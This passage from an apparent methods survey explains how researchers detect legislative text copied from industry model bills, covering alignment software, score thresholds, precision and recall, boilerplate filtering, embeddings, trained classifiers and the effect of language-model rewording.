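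Wilkerson and colleagues also sped up the alignment itself. They assumed that the best alignment of two sections must run through the 10-grams that retrieval had already found in both, and built outward from those 10-grams. The resulting alignment can score below the true best.

Their pipeline matched 312 of the 432 substantive sections of the Affordable Care Act to sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of those bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the act. A match does not prove that the earlier bill was the source. Even so, failed bills are worth collecting for a study of industry drafting, because a provision that a trade group wrote for one may appear years later in a law with a different sponsor.

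### The Legislative Influence Detector

The Chicago fellows' software, the Legislative Influence Detector, combines a search engine, Elasticsearch, with Smith-Waterman alignment. When a user pastes in a bill, Elasticsearch compares it with every bill and model in the collection and picks the 100 documents with the highest *Lucene scores*, named after the search library inside Elasticsearch. The program then aligns the bill with each of the 100 and lists the best matches, with the shared text highlighted. The Lucene score is used only to pick the candidates. The team's published files give the Lucene score and alignment score for each match, along with the position of the passage in each document, so other researchers can check the match by reading it.

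*The Legislative Influence Detector* reports that the system cuts the time needed to trace a bill from days to seconds. Reporters around the country have used it, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The Wisconsin case showed its value. Joe Walsh, who worked on the software, estimated in the *University of Chicago Magazine* that the press published about a thousand articles on the bill. Few of them mentioned that most of its text already existed in other states.

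The detector misses bills copied from unpublished models and bills rewritten to avoid detection. It also counts synonyms, such as "16" and "sixteen", as mismatches. The two-stage design adds other limits.

The most important weakness of the Legislative Influence Detector is that it is least reliable for long bills, such as omnibus and budget bills. It runs Smith-Waterman only on documents that its search engine has already chosen, and the search engine scores whole documents. The search engine uses short phrases as well as single words, and Data Science for Social Good's slides on the project, *Legislative Influence Detector* (2015), show the index splitting a clause into sequences such as "federal land manager". Even so, one copied page adds very little to the score of a 900-page bill, and a hundred shorter bills on the same subject may rank above it. Data Science for Social Good argues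 that Smith-Waterman will find a single page written by a lobbyist in a bill of that length, while a bag-of-words method will struggle. Smith-Waterman can do this, but only if the search engine has selected the bill.

*FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for checking whether a text appears, whole or in part, in a large collection, and tests how well search-engine scores reveal a shared passage. For each of three collections, the team made 1,000 texts that each contained a lightly edited passage from the collection amid unrelated material. They made another 1,000 by shuffling and paraphrasing the contents of documents in the collection, so that each text closely resembled a document but shared no long passage with it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a standard search-engine formula called BM25 scored 0.57 and 0.58 on two collections and 0.07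 on Wikipedia, where it nearly always gave higher scores to the lookalikes than to the texts with copied passages.

This test was deliberately hard, and it used BM25 to decide whether documents shared a passage rather than to list 100 candidates, so it does not show how many copied bills the detector's first stage misses. It does suggest splitting bills into sections before searching, as Wilkerson and colleagues did, because it shows that similarity between whole documents is poor evidence of a shared passage.

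FindMyText scored above 0.99 on all three collections. It hashes every 4-gram and keeps only the smallest hash in each window of six, a technique called *winnowing*. This makes the index much smaller while guaranteeing that documents sharing an identical run of nine words have at least one hash in common. The program then checks whether the shared hashes appear in the same order and with the same spacing. If a passage begins at character 500 of one document and character 9,000 of another, the positions of each shared hash within it should differ by about 8,500 characters. A chain of such hashes indicates copying, while scattered ones indicate a common subject. Searching 50 million web pages took less than half a second.

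A method like this could replace the search-engine stage for bills, but the test provides little evidence of how well it finds very short passages. The test's positive examples shared about half a page, and pairs with only a sentence or two in common counted as having no match, so a pair sharing only a one-sentence exemption would have been labeled the same way.

### When retrieval is unnecessary

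A study limited to AI bills may not need retrieval, which exists to save computing time. The study by the ACLU and Brown University covers 1,804 state and federal bills. Comparing all of them with three model bills takes 5,412 alignments, which an ordinary computer can probably finish in minutes. Comparing all of them with one another takes about 1.6 million, roughly the number that Wilkerson and colleagues ran in 28 minutes on 50 processors. Whole bills are longer than sections, so the job would take longer, but it is still feasible. Such a study can align every pair and avoid the risk that retrieval misses a copied clause.

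It would still need retrieval to look for sources outside the AI bills. A definition that appears in a dozen of these bills may come from an older insurance or privacy law, and finding that law means searching hundreds of thousands of bills unrelated to AI.

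## Deciding when a match counts as copying

Local alignment gives a score to any two bills, even unrelated ones. Linder and colleagues obtained about 225 million alignments from their state bills, with an average score of 21.8, which takes about seven matching words. About 1.3 million alignments scored above 100, and about 43,000 scored above 1,000. Researchers who count copied bills therefore have to choose a *threshold*, the score above which they count a match as copying. Raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000 would remove 97 percent of these matches.

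### The newspapers' 100-point score

The 2019 newspaper investigation used a simpler measure than local alignment. Rob O'Dell, a journalist at *The Arizona Republic*, built a program that ranked bills by the number and length of the word strings they shared with a model, as he explained in an interview with the Center for Public Integrity. The full rule had four steps:

1. The program compared a model with a bill only if the two had at least one keyword in common, such as "guns" or "abortion". Some bills had 30 to 40 keywords.
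2. It then looked for a string of six or more words that appeared in both texts. For this search it *stemmed* the words, which means that it reduced each to its root, so that "walks", "walked" and "walking" all became "walk".
3. If it found such a string, it gave the pair a score out of 100. The score depended on the length of the longest string they shared, the number of shared strings of five or more words, and the number of shared strings of ten or more words.
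4. The team counted a bill as copied if it scored 80 or higher.

The keywords retrieve candidate texts for comparison. Without them, the program would have had to compare about 2 billion pairs of texts. The narrower search still kept the equivalent of more than 150 computers running for months.

Editing affects the three measures in the score differently. Suppose a legislator copies a 60-word passage exactly, producing one 60-word string. If a drafting office then changes every eighth word, the longest string falls to seven words and no string of ten remains, but there are now seven strings of seven words. The edited copy therefore still adds something to the score through the count of shorter strings. If the office changes every fifth word, only four-word strings are left, and the passage adds nothing to the score.

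Joe Walsh of the Chicago team reviewed the newspapers' method and praised it as "easy to show and explain", according to the Center for Public Integrity. That is an advantage in journalism, where readers have to understand what a flag means. However, the published explanation leaves out how the program weighted the three measures, so other researchers cannot reproduce a score of 80 exactly. A higher score means that copying is more likely, but a score of 80 does not mean there is an 80 percent chance that the bill is a copy.

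The team chose a cut-off of 80 out of caution, and found more than 10,000 copied bills. It estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cut-off were probably copies, but matched less of a model's text. If so, the team found only about half of the copying that the program could have detected. The count also misses bills copied from models that the reporters never obtained.

The missing half may matter more to a study of industry drafting than to the newspapers. A bill that takes only one exemption from a trade group's model bill, or that a committee has heavily amended, shares less text with the model bill than one copied whole, so it is more likely to score below 80.

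### Precision and recall

Researchers measure the errors of a rule like this with *recall*, the share of copied bills that it flags, and *precision*, the share of flagged bills that are copies.

Suppose a collection contains 1,800 AI bills, about as many as Pham and colleagues searched, and legislators copied 40 of them from a known model. The software flags 30 of the 40 copies, so its recall is 75 percent. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 1,760 bills, or about 18. Its precision is therefore 30 out of 48, or about 63 percent. More than a third of the flags are wrong despite the low error rate, because uncopied bills outnumber copies 44 to 1.

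Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The error rates in this table are also invented, but they change in the direction that real ones do:

| Threshold | Copies flagged (recall) | False alarms among other bills | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 36 | 88 | 29% |
| Middle | 75% | 1% | 30 | 18 | 63% |
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 20 | 2 | 91% |

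Data Science for Social Good warns users of its published matches that they face this trade-off whatever cut-off they choose.

The middle row shows that a total can be nearly right because errors offset each other. The software flags 48 bills when the true number is 40, because 18 wrong flags more than offset 10 missed copies. A researcher who knew both error rates could correct the total by multiplying the number of flags by precision and dividing by recall, which here gives 48 × 0.625 ÷ 0.75 = 40. Reading the flagged bills is enough to estimate precision. Estimating recall is harder, because it requires finding copies that the software missed.

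Precision also depends on how common copying is. If legislators had copied only 4 of the 1,800 bills, the same software at the middle threshold would flag 3 of them and 18 others, and precision would fall to 14 percent. A precision figure from one collection is a poor guide to precision in another where copying is rarer.

The cut-off should also depend on the size of the collection. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent on the newspapers' collection of nearly a million bills would have produced nearly 10,000 wrong flags, about as many as the copied bills they reported. No team can read every match at that scale, so it was reasonable for the newspapers to set a strict cut-off and accept that they would miss many copies.

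### Boilerplate

Many false alarms come from boilerplate. Linder and colleagues give the example of a New Jersey bill that would limit health insurers' policies toward optometrists. It opens with a standard formula about the Senate and General Assembly enacting the law. Another state's bills could share 14 words of this formula, and under the team's scoring, that match alone would earn 42 points, about twice the average score.

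A program can easily remove such formulas, but whole provisions can be boilerplate too. Wilkerson and colleagues count sections that authorize spending, set up commissions, require reports, adjust amounts for inflation or protect whistleblowers as boilerplate. These sections have legal effect, and drafters copy them, but they are usually peripheral to a bill's purpose.

Wilkerson and colleagues dealt with boilerplate by training a program to recognize it. They began by having people label examples. They took the alignments between the Affordable Care Act and other bills in the same Congress, kept those that covered at least 7 percent of a section, and drew 3,400 at random. Two members of the team and a research assistant then judged whether each pair of passages contained the same "policy idea", by which they meant wording that sets out what governments, businesses or citizens can or cannot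 do. They sorted the pairs into six categories:

- a clear match
- a likely match
- the same topic with a different idea, such as subsidies for training nurses and for training dentists
- a similar idea on a different topic, such as subsidies for training nurses and for training engineers
- boilerplate
- junk, mostly short and often incomprehensible fragments

Only about 16 percent of the pairs were clear or likely matches, and boilerplate was the largest category. The three readers agreed more than 90 percent of the time on whether a pair shared a policy idea, so the labels are fairly reliable.

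The team used these labels to train a *support vector machine*, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into two groups. It found 91.1 percent of the boilerplate, and 76.5 percent of the text it marked as boilerplate was boilerplate.

A program like this needs care with AI bills. Pham and colleagues report that about 30 percent of the bills in their collection mainly set up task forces. Most of the text in such a bill covers appointing members and setting a date for a report, and the congressional readers would have labelled that text boilerplate. A filter trained on their labels could remove nearly the whole bill. That would matter little in a study of industry drafting, since few companies have reason to write a task force's membership rules, but it would badly distort a study of how AI bills spread between states.

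Linder and colleagues objected to the trained filter. Labelling examples is expensive and people make mistakes. The filter also forces every passage to be either boilerplate or not, when many are somewhere in between. Instead of removing passages, Linder and colleagues reduce the scores of those that use common wording. For each alignment they calculate its *cosine similarity* with 1,000 other alignments that they picked at random. This is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how alike two texts' vocabularies are. If *S* is the original score and *m* is the average of the 1,000 similarities, the adjusted score is

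*S* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose two alignments both score 200. One is full of words such as "section" and "legislature" and has an average similarity of 0.6, so its score drops to 80. The other is about automated hiring decisions and has an average similarity of 0.1, so its score drops only to 180.

This method needs no labels and treats every word in the collection alike, but its discount is proportional, so a long stretch of boilerplate can still outrank a short, important clause. In the same example, a boilerplate passage with an original score of 1,000 would keep 400 points, more than twice as many as the hiring clause. Linder and colleagues did not test their method against the trained filter and say they cannot tell whether it works better.

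Neither method detects boilerplate that is specific to one subject. If forty AI bills take their definition of "artificial intelligence" from the same federal statute, that definition will still be distinctive compared with the text of bills on roads or schools, so it will keep most of its score. One way to catch such boilerplate is to compare each shared passage with federal law and technical standards before counting it.

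### A test against human readers

Once Wilkerson and colleagues had removed the predicted boilerplate, they tested whether the alignment score alone could pick out the shared policy ideas. They set aside 500 of the labelled pairs, fitted the rule to the other 2,900 and checked it on the 500, repeating this 1,000 times. The best threshold was 1,046, with 97.3 percent recall and 65 percent precision. The precision estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from about 55 to 74 percent.

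The rule was right about 92 percent of the pairs, but a rule that rejected every pair would have been right about 84 percent, since only 16 percent were matches. In a batch of 500 pairs, about 80 would be real matches, and the rule would find 78 of them. It would also wrongly accept about 42 of the other 420, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. In the invented collection of 1,800 AI bills, a rule with these error rates would find 39 of the 40 copies but would also flag 176 other bills, so its precision would be only 18 percent.

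Most of the wrongly accepted pairs turned out to be boilerplate that the filter had missed. The team improved the filter by grouping all the alignments in that Congress and looking through the groups with 50 or more sections, since wording that appears in so many places is often boilerplate. They also labelled another 2,000 high-scoring alignments. The final rule kept a pair of sections only if it met three conditions:

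1. Its score was above 1,046.
2. It contained "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended".
3. The filter did not classify it as boilerplate.

The legal words in the second condition appeared in 99.7 percent of the shared policy ideas and in 70 percent of the other pairs, so this condition removes some noise and loses almost no shared policy ideas. It could lose more in a search for carve-outs, because a company can obtain an exemption through a definition, such as a sentence saying that "automated decision system" does not include a spreadsheet. If that sentence is the only text that two bills share, the rule would discard the match because the sentence contains none of the required words.

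A threshold that suits one subject may also be wrong for another. Members of Congress introduce hundreds of nearly identical bills to suspend import duties on particular products, and two of them may differ only in the thickness they give for a textile fiber. These bills have very high alignment scores although each does something different. Bills that transfer land, name buildings or authorize commemorative coins cause similar trouble. Wilkerson and colleagues left these subjects out when they extended the analysis from the Affordable Care Act to the whole Congress. Leaving them out and removing boilerplate cut the number of matches between introduced bills and later laws from 3,860 to 2,474.

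The test also measures whether two provisions express the same idea, which is slightly different from whether they share a drafting source, as a study of industry drafting would measure. The readers counted subsidies for training nurses and for training engineers as different ideas. But if the two provisions share 80 words, one drafter probably copied the other, or both used the same template. Some pairs that count as errors in this test would therefore count as successes in a study of who wrote the text.

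### Three checks on state bills

Because Linder and colleagues had no large set of state bills that people had labelled as copies, they checked whether alignment scores agreed with three other sources of information about which bills and states are similar.

The team checked the alignment scores against tables in which NCSL lists state bills on a common subject. They sampled 100 pages from NCSL's website, found 34 usable tables, and aligned the 1,000 listed bills that were also in their collection. This gave about 490,000 pairs of bills from different states, of which 6 percent appeared in the same table. Pairs that scored above 100 were very likely to share a table, so precision was high. Recall at that threshold was close to zero because most pairs in the same table had low scores. To compare methods, they combined precision and recall at every threshold into one number between 0 and 1.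 Guessing would score 0.06, a comparison of vocabulary alone scored 0.15, and alignment scored 0.17.

The low recall is less worrying than it looks, because NCSL would list two bills on the same subject in the same table even if the legislators wrote them without seeing each other's text. The check shows that a high score is a good sign that two bills concern the same policy. It cannot show how many copied bills the method misses, because the tables do not record copying. The method's advantage over vocabulary comparison is probably small because NCSL groups bills by subject, and a shared vocabulary is enough to identify a shared subject.

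Linder and colleagues also compared whole states. An earlier study, which Bruce Desmarais of the same team co-wrote, had used the order in which states adopted policies to infer which states regularly follow which others. Linder and colleagues added up the alignment scores between the bills of each of the 1,225 pairs of states. The total was about 46 percent higher for pairs where the earlier study had found such a tie, after allowing for the number of years of data available for each state. This supports the general idea that shared text follows the known routes by which policies spread. It provides little evidence for or against any particular threshold, because the totals include millions of tiny matches.

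The remaining check used published estimates of legislators' positions on a left-right scale. The team could place the sponsors of about 60 percent of the bills, which gave nearly 90 million pairs. If high scores reflect shared policy, they should be more common between bills whose sponsors have similar politics. The team found a strong relationship between score and political similarity among the highest-scoring pairs, but almost none among pairs with typical scores. This suggests that most low scores are noise and that a researcher should look only at the top of the range.

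Comparing the sponsors' politics is a better check on matches for ideological model bills than for commercial ones. A company that wants an exemption has good reason to offer its draft to legislators of both parties, and the resulting bills would have high similarity scores but sponsors with very different politics. A study of industry drafting should not discount such matches.

The Chicago team came closest to a direct test on state bills when it tuned its software on 165 hand-labelled bills. It kept the scoring settings that best separated the copied pairs from the rest of the 13,530 possible pairs. This was a sensible way to choose settings, but the results probably overstate how well those settings work on other bills, since settings usually perform best on the examples used to pick them. The measure the team optimized can also look good when copies are very rare and most flagged pairs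 are not copies, which is partly why Linder and colleagues used a measure based on precision and recall for their NCSL check.

### What happens to a copied sentence

Each team scores matches differently, so the thresholds are easier to compare by how much copied text they require. Data Science for Social Good found decent matches only above 100 points, or 50 matching words at 2 points each. Linder and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 50 points for finding very similar bills, or 17 matching words at 3 points each. The congressional threshold of 1,046 points requires 523 matching characters, or roughly 85 words.

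The table shows how these rules would treat a 40-word exemption that a legislator copies word for word from a company's draft into an otherwise original bill. It also includes the rule Pham and colleagues used on AI bills, which requires ten closely matching sentences.

| Rule | Threshold | Result for the exemption | Counts as copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Science for Social Good | 100 points | 80 points | No |
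| Linder and colleagues | 50 points | 120 points before the boilerplate discount | Probably |
| Wilkerson and colleagues | 1,046 points | about 500 points | No |
| Pham and colleagues | 10 sentences | 1 sentence | No |

Most of these rules miss the exemption because they use length as a sign of copying. This works well for whole bills but badly for exemptions, which may be the only part of a bill a company cares about.

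Lowering the threshold would catch more copies, but it would also produce many more false alarms that somebody has to read. In the invented collection of 1,800 AI bills, the low threshold flags 124. At ten minutes each, a researcher could check them all in about 20 hours, discard the 88 wrong ones and keep 36 of the 40 copies. On the newspapers' collection, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce nearly 50,000 wrong flags, which would take one person about four years to check. A study limited to AI bills can therefore use a much lower threshold than the newspapers could.

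Someone has to read the matches whatever threshold is used. The Center for Public Integrity's *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a public search tool that grew out of the newspaper investigation, advises users to look at the matching passages and confirm that the shared language is substantive. Readers of AI bills would need to agree on a written rule for what counts as substantive before they start, and at least two people should apply it to the same sample to see how often they disagree. Wilkerson and colleagues began labelling without clear instructions and refined their categories as difficult cases came up. That is a reasonable way to develop a rule, but researchers who do this should relabel the early cases once the rule is settled.

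## Matching reworded text

Smith-Waterman alignment tolerates a few changed words, but its score falls quickly when a drafter keeps an idea and rewrites the sentences. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (Kim, Griggs and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from two wilderness bills in the 2009–2010 Congress. Both bills require a federal official to file a map of the protected land with one House committee and one Senate committee, and to keep the map open to the public, but they name the committees in opposite orders. Alignment matches words in order, so it can match either committee's name but not both, and the skipped words lower the score. The bills also count the official's deadline from different events, which lowers the score further. Software that compares meaning can recognize such pairs, but it also makes errors.

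### Sentence embeddings

A *sentence embedding* is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a sentence. Training adjusts the network so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, the invented clauses "An employer must tell an applicant when software screens the application" and "Candidates have a right to notice of automated screening" share no words, so alignment gives them a score of zero, but their embeddings should be close.

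The usual measure of closeness is the *cosine similarity* of the two lists, *u* and *v*:

(*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the score. If embeddings had three numbers, (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) would score 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) would score 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2.

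Embeddings also take little compute. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses them to find overlapping research proposals and notes that each text goes through the network only once. Comparing every pair afterwards takes only fast arithmetic, so embeddings can be used to retrieve candidate matches.

Choosing a similarity cut-off is hard. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes a research assistant for studying Congress that searches bill summaries with a cut-off of 0.4. A query about immigration reform returned 100 bills. A cut-off that low helps find bills on a topic, but not copied text. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, by contrast, found 88 shared sentences that scored at least 0.98. Such sentences are nearly identical, and the same documents shared 6,239 ten-word phrases, so the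 embeddings probably found little that word matching had missed.

Reworded copies score in between, as do many unrelated pairs. Kim and colleagues computed embeddings for 126,541 subsections of bills from the 2009–2010 Congress and had people read a random sample of the pairs that scored between 0.85 and 1. Even after the team removed boilerplate, 51 percent of the sampled pairs were unrelated. Newer embedding models are probably better, but people still have to read high-scoring pairs to confirm a match.

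The team also checked for related pairs below 0.85. It ran a trained classifier on 2,468 random pairs from that range, and a person then read 213 of them, including all those the classifier marked as related. None shared a policy idea, apart from two pairs of boilerplate. This check could still have missed many copies, because 126,541 subsections make 8 billion pairs. If one pair in a million were a missed copy, there would be thousands of them, but a sample of this size would almost certainly contain none.

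### Training a classifier on pairs of provisions

A *pair classifier* assigns a pair of texts to a category. It processes the two texts together, rather than separately as an embedding network does, so it can compare a changed word with its counterpart. It needs labelled examples for training. Kim and colleagues had nine people sort 4,721 pairs of subsections into five classes. Two people labelled each pair, and a third resolved disagreements.

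The last column of the table shows how well the best classifier identified each class. The score, called F1, combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

| Class | Meaning | Labelled pairs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | The same text | 801 | 96.9 |
| Almost identical | Minor changes that leave the policy idea practically the same | 524 | 77.6 |
| Related | More than half of the text in common, with an idea added or removed | 679 | 76.3 |
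| Partially related | Less than half of the text in common | 300 | 51.9 |
| Unrelated | No policy idea in common | 2,417 | 97.1 |

The classes distinguish changes in wording from changes in policy. For example, replacing "tax credit" with "tax exemption" changes one word but may also change the policy.

Because labelling is slow, the team also used a program to make synthetic pairs. The program took a real subsection and altered a set share of it by swapping words, substituting synonyms, deleting phrases and inserting phrases from another subsection. Light changes produced an "almost identical" pair, and heavy ones a "partially related" pair. Many of the altered texts are ungrammatical, but training on them improved accuracy. The best classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, reached 86.9 percent accuracy when trained on 3,305 human-labelled pairs alone, and 88.9 percent when trained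 on 10,000 synthetic pairs first. With 100,000 synthetic pairs, 1,500 human labels gave better results than 3,305 labels without synthetic data. Needing fewer human labels matters for AI legislation because nobody has published thousands of labelled pairs of AI provisions.

When the team trained alignment on the same data, it classified about 60 percent of pairs correctly. Labeling every pair unrelated would have been correct for about half. The comparison is somewhat unfair to alignment, which had to sort pairs into five classes using a single score, but it still shows that alignment is poor at distinguishing degrees of rewording.

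The classifier's advantage was smaller on sections than on subsections. On 1,091 pairs of sections that Wilkerson and colleagues had labelled for their study of the Affordable Care Act, the classifier was 52.4 percent accurate, against 42.8 percent for alignment. The two sets of categories did not correspond exactly, which explains some of the drop. A classifier trained on bills from Congress would probably lose accuracy again on state AI bills, which follow different drafting habits and use newer vocabulary.

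To compare whole bills, the team found the best match in bill B for each subsection of bill A and scored it from 0 for unrelated to 4 for identical. It divided the sum of these scores by the highest possible total, repeated the calculation from B to A, and kept the larger result so that a short bill copied into a long one would still score high. For example, if a legislator copies a ten-subsection model bill into a 100-subsection omnibus bill, the calculation from the model bill gives 40 ÷ 40 = 1, although the calculation from the omnibus bill may give only 0.1.

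The team had no hand-labelled set of whole bills, so it tested these scores against lobbying reports, assuming that bills many lobbyists report together are probably related. The classifier's average score rose from 0.06 for pairs that never appeared together to 0.33 for pairs that appeared together at least 300 times, while the alignment score rose from 0.002 to 0.24. The classifier therefore found more similarity among related bills than alignment did, but it also gave much higher scores to bills with no known connection. Length may account for part of the rise, since the bills lobbyists most often report together are very long, and a longer bill has more chances to contain a match.

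The method can miss shared exemptions in two ways. If two bills of 20 subsections share one identical exemption and nothing else, their score is 4 ÷ 80 = 0.05, which is below the average for unconnected bills. A study of industry drafting should therefore keep the scores for individual subsections. The team also discarded subsections of 30 words or fewer and those under standard headings, including "Definitions". A study of AI bills would have to include them, since either kind can contain an exemption.

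### Asking a language model to compare provisions

A large language model can compare two provisions without training on labelled pairs. A researcher gives it both texts and a written rule, such as the five classes above, and asks for a category and the words that support it. The model processes each pair separately, so this method suits a shortlist produced by embeddings or n-grams.

Language models can also trace changes that leave no shared text. An amendment may strike section 4 without quoting the words it removes, so methods that look for shared wording cannot match it to the deleted text. Rodilla's *Large Language Models for Text Reuse* describes using language models to handle such amendments among about 93,000 in the Spanish Parliament from 1996 to 2019, with more than 5,000 coded by hand as a check. The conference abstract gives no accuracy figure. The problem also applies to American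 bills, because a trade group may care more about deleting a duty than about adding an exemption.

Published accuracy figures come from related tasks. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested how well systems that search statutes answer questions about unemployment law in all 50 states. The best system, STARA, agreed with the U.S. Department of Labor's answers 83 percent of the time and outperformed commercial tools from Westlaw and Lexis. The researchers checked its apparent errors against the statutes and found that many were correct answers, because the department had overlooked provisions. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92 percent.

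*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* compared researchers' answers with a model's. Two researchers answered 30 questions about each of 36 guidance documents, such as whether a document discusses deepfakes, and resolved their disagreements. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer in 86.6 percent of cases. The researchers rechecked the 145 cases where it differed and decided that Claude had been right in 60. In one of these, both researchers had missed a passage in Delaware's guidance about using AI to impersonate people.

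These results suggest that current models can reliably tell whether a bill contains a particular kind of provision, and that human labels are an imperfect standard for judging the models. Neither study tested whether a model can tell if one provision is a reworded copy of another, which is harder because the answer depends on where the text came from as well as what it means.

### Similar ideas from separate drafters

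Separate drafters rarely choose the same words, but they can easily have the same idea, so a match in meaning is weaker evidence of copying than a match in wording. Better models cannot solve this problem. Legislators who worry about automated hiring tend to consider the same few remedies, such as notice to applicants, a right to appeal and regular testing for bias.

Suppose that 200 of 1,800 AI bills require notice of an automated decision, and that ten of those 200 reword a notice clause from a company's model bill. Software that compared the bills with the clause and judged meaning perfectly would flag all 200. Its precision as a detector of copying would be 5 percent, and judging meaning more accurately would not raise it.

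Details that the policy does not require can narrow the list. If a bill contains the same seven exemptions as a model bill in the same order, coincidence is unlikely, even if every sentence is new. An unusual threshold or pairing of duties is similar evidence. A language model could look for such details, but a person would still have to check how often they appear in other bills to judge how unusual they are.

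The results are also harder to show to a reader. Alignment highlights the matching passage, which anyone can check and a sponsor can hardly dispute, whereas comparing embeddings gives only a similarity score, such as 0.87. A language model can give reasons for a match, but they may be wrong, and the model may answer differently if the researcher rephrases the question. It is safer to use these methods to find candidates and then publish the two provisions side by side. The researcher should describe such matches as similar in substance and count them separately from copied text.

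### Rewriting by language models

Rewording a bill used to take a drafter's time, but a language model can now do it in seconds and keep most of the meaning. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), four of the researchers compared 20 Reddit texts with versions rewritten by language models and gave the rewrites an average score of 2.97 out of 3 for preserving meaning. That is a small sample, and small changes in wording matter more in legal text than in a Reddit post, but a legislator's office could correct a few errors by hand.

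The best measurements of how rewording affects detection come from PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis. These measurements use scientific articles, not legislation. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which language models rewrote paragraphs from one article and the organizers inserted them into another article on a similar subject. A program that looks for overlapping n-grams found 8 percent of the rewritten text, compared with 35 percent of the copied text in a 2012 collection, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

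The best embedding model found 82 percent of the copied text, and 58 percent of what it flagged was copied. Two other embedding models did much worse. They flagged copied paragraphs less often than uncopied ones that a language model had rewritten. The organizers suspect this was because the two articles in each pair were already close in subject. Comparing AI bills on the same subject could produce the same errors.

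Detection was also harder when the language model was told to reword the text more thoroughly. Under one set of instructions, it had to keep as few of the original words as possible, which anyone trying to hide a source could also do.

The next year's competition was more encouraging. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which language models merged two to four articles into a new one, and teams had to find the sources among 100,000 articles. The main test used 200 merged articles. BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks documents by shared words, put 58 percent of the sources among its first ten results, against 45 percent for embeddings alone. The best system searched for each sentence separately, combined both methods and reached 85 percent. Its developers also tried searching with longer passages, but single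 sentences worked best.

Word matching did well because technical terms survived the rewriting. Defined terms play a similar role in bills, since a phrase such as "consequential decision" determines what the law covers. A drafter who wants uniform rules in many states also has a reason to keep the exact wording, because courts may interpret different words differently. But a language model can replace a defined term throughout a bill as easily as it can reword a sentence. Greiner-Petter and colleagues also caution that word matching needs texts long enough to contain several such terms. A 40-word exemption may contain only one, which dozens of unrelated bills may also use.

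According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), marking the exact boundaries of a copied passage is less meaningful once the text shares little wording with its source. The ACLU and Brown University searched AI bills for text from model bills by counting the insertions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into another, so their search would have missed a thoroughly rewritten copy.

Nobody has measured how often legislators or lobbyists use language models to reword model bills. They may do it to fit a state's drafting style rather than to hide copying. Either way, counts of copied bills from before and after these tools became common are not directly comparable. If the count for AI bills falls between 2023 and 2027, that could mean legislators copied less, or that they copied as much but reworded more.

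## From shared text to an industry author

Suppose a company's draft and a state bill share a distinctive 300-word passage. The company may have written that part of the bill, but the overlap could also have arisen in several other ways. Determining which explanation is right requires closely comparing the dates and wording, and usually evidence from outside both texts.

### How two texts come to match

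Some model bills may have copied from the legislation they resemble. Pham and colleagues found three bills from 2023 that closely resemble Workday's model bill, although the public first saw the model in March 2024. Some or all of these bills may have influenced Workday's drafting, or Workday may have shown legislators its draft in private. The researchers could not tell which. The same uncertainty applies to their other two models. Four bills from 2023 resemble the Lawyers' Committee's model, which came out that December, and two from 2024 resemble ALEC's, which was not final until August, when most legislatures had finished for the year. Because the team used only the latest version of each bill, a bill from 2023 may also contain a passage that a committee added in 2024.

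The drafters of both texts may also have used a third text. *Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, 2026), a report on privacy laws for the campaign group Issue One, describes how state legislators took concepts and definitions from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's 2018 privacy act. Definitions shared by two privacy bills may therefore come from either law.

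Legislators also copy one another, so a company's wording can reach states where the company has no contacts. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, the article that made Workday's model public, reports that bills in Illinois and Rhode Island closely resemble parts of the model. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in either state. If so, the wording probably came through somebody else's bill. It may have spread through a working group, convened by Connecticut state senator James Maroney, in which legislators from many states try to harmonize their bills. A Workday executive addressed the group on March 1, 2024, but legislators had introduced the Illinois and Rhode Island bills in January and February, so that presentation cannot have been the source.

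Finally, a company may have supplied only one clause of a bill. In 2015 a Washington state legislator introduced a bill to give people more control over their voice recordings, fingerprints and face scans. Before it became law in 2017, lobbyists for Amazon and other firms persuaded lawmakers to insert alternative language, "often verbatim", according to Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021). An internal Amazon document predicted that the law would have "little, if any" direct impact on the company's practices. The clauses Amazon supplied may have mattered more to the company than the rest of the law.

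### Working out which text came first

Dates are the easiest evidence to get, but usually only the bill's date is public, because companies seldom publish when they started a draft.

Researchers should take bill dates from the legislature's own site. Zeng and colleagues, for example, say Washington's 2019 privacy bill was introduced eight days after a committee hearing on it, and Utah's 2022 bill two days after its hearing. These errors hardly affect their argument, but an error of a week could reverse a conclusion about who copied whom.

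The order of a bill's versions can further narrow down the source of shared text. If a passage from a company's draft first appears in the bill after a committee meeting, researchers can look for who proposed the amendment. If a company's template contains wording that a committee introduced, the template came later, unless the company gave the committee that wording.

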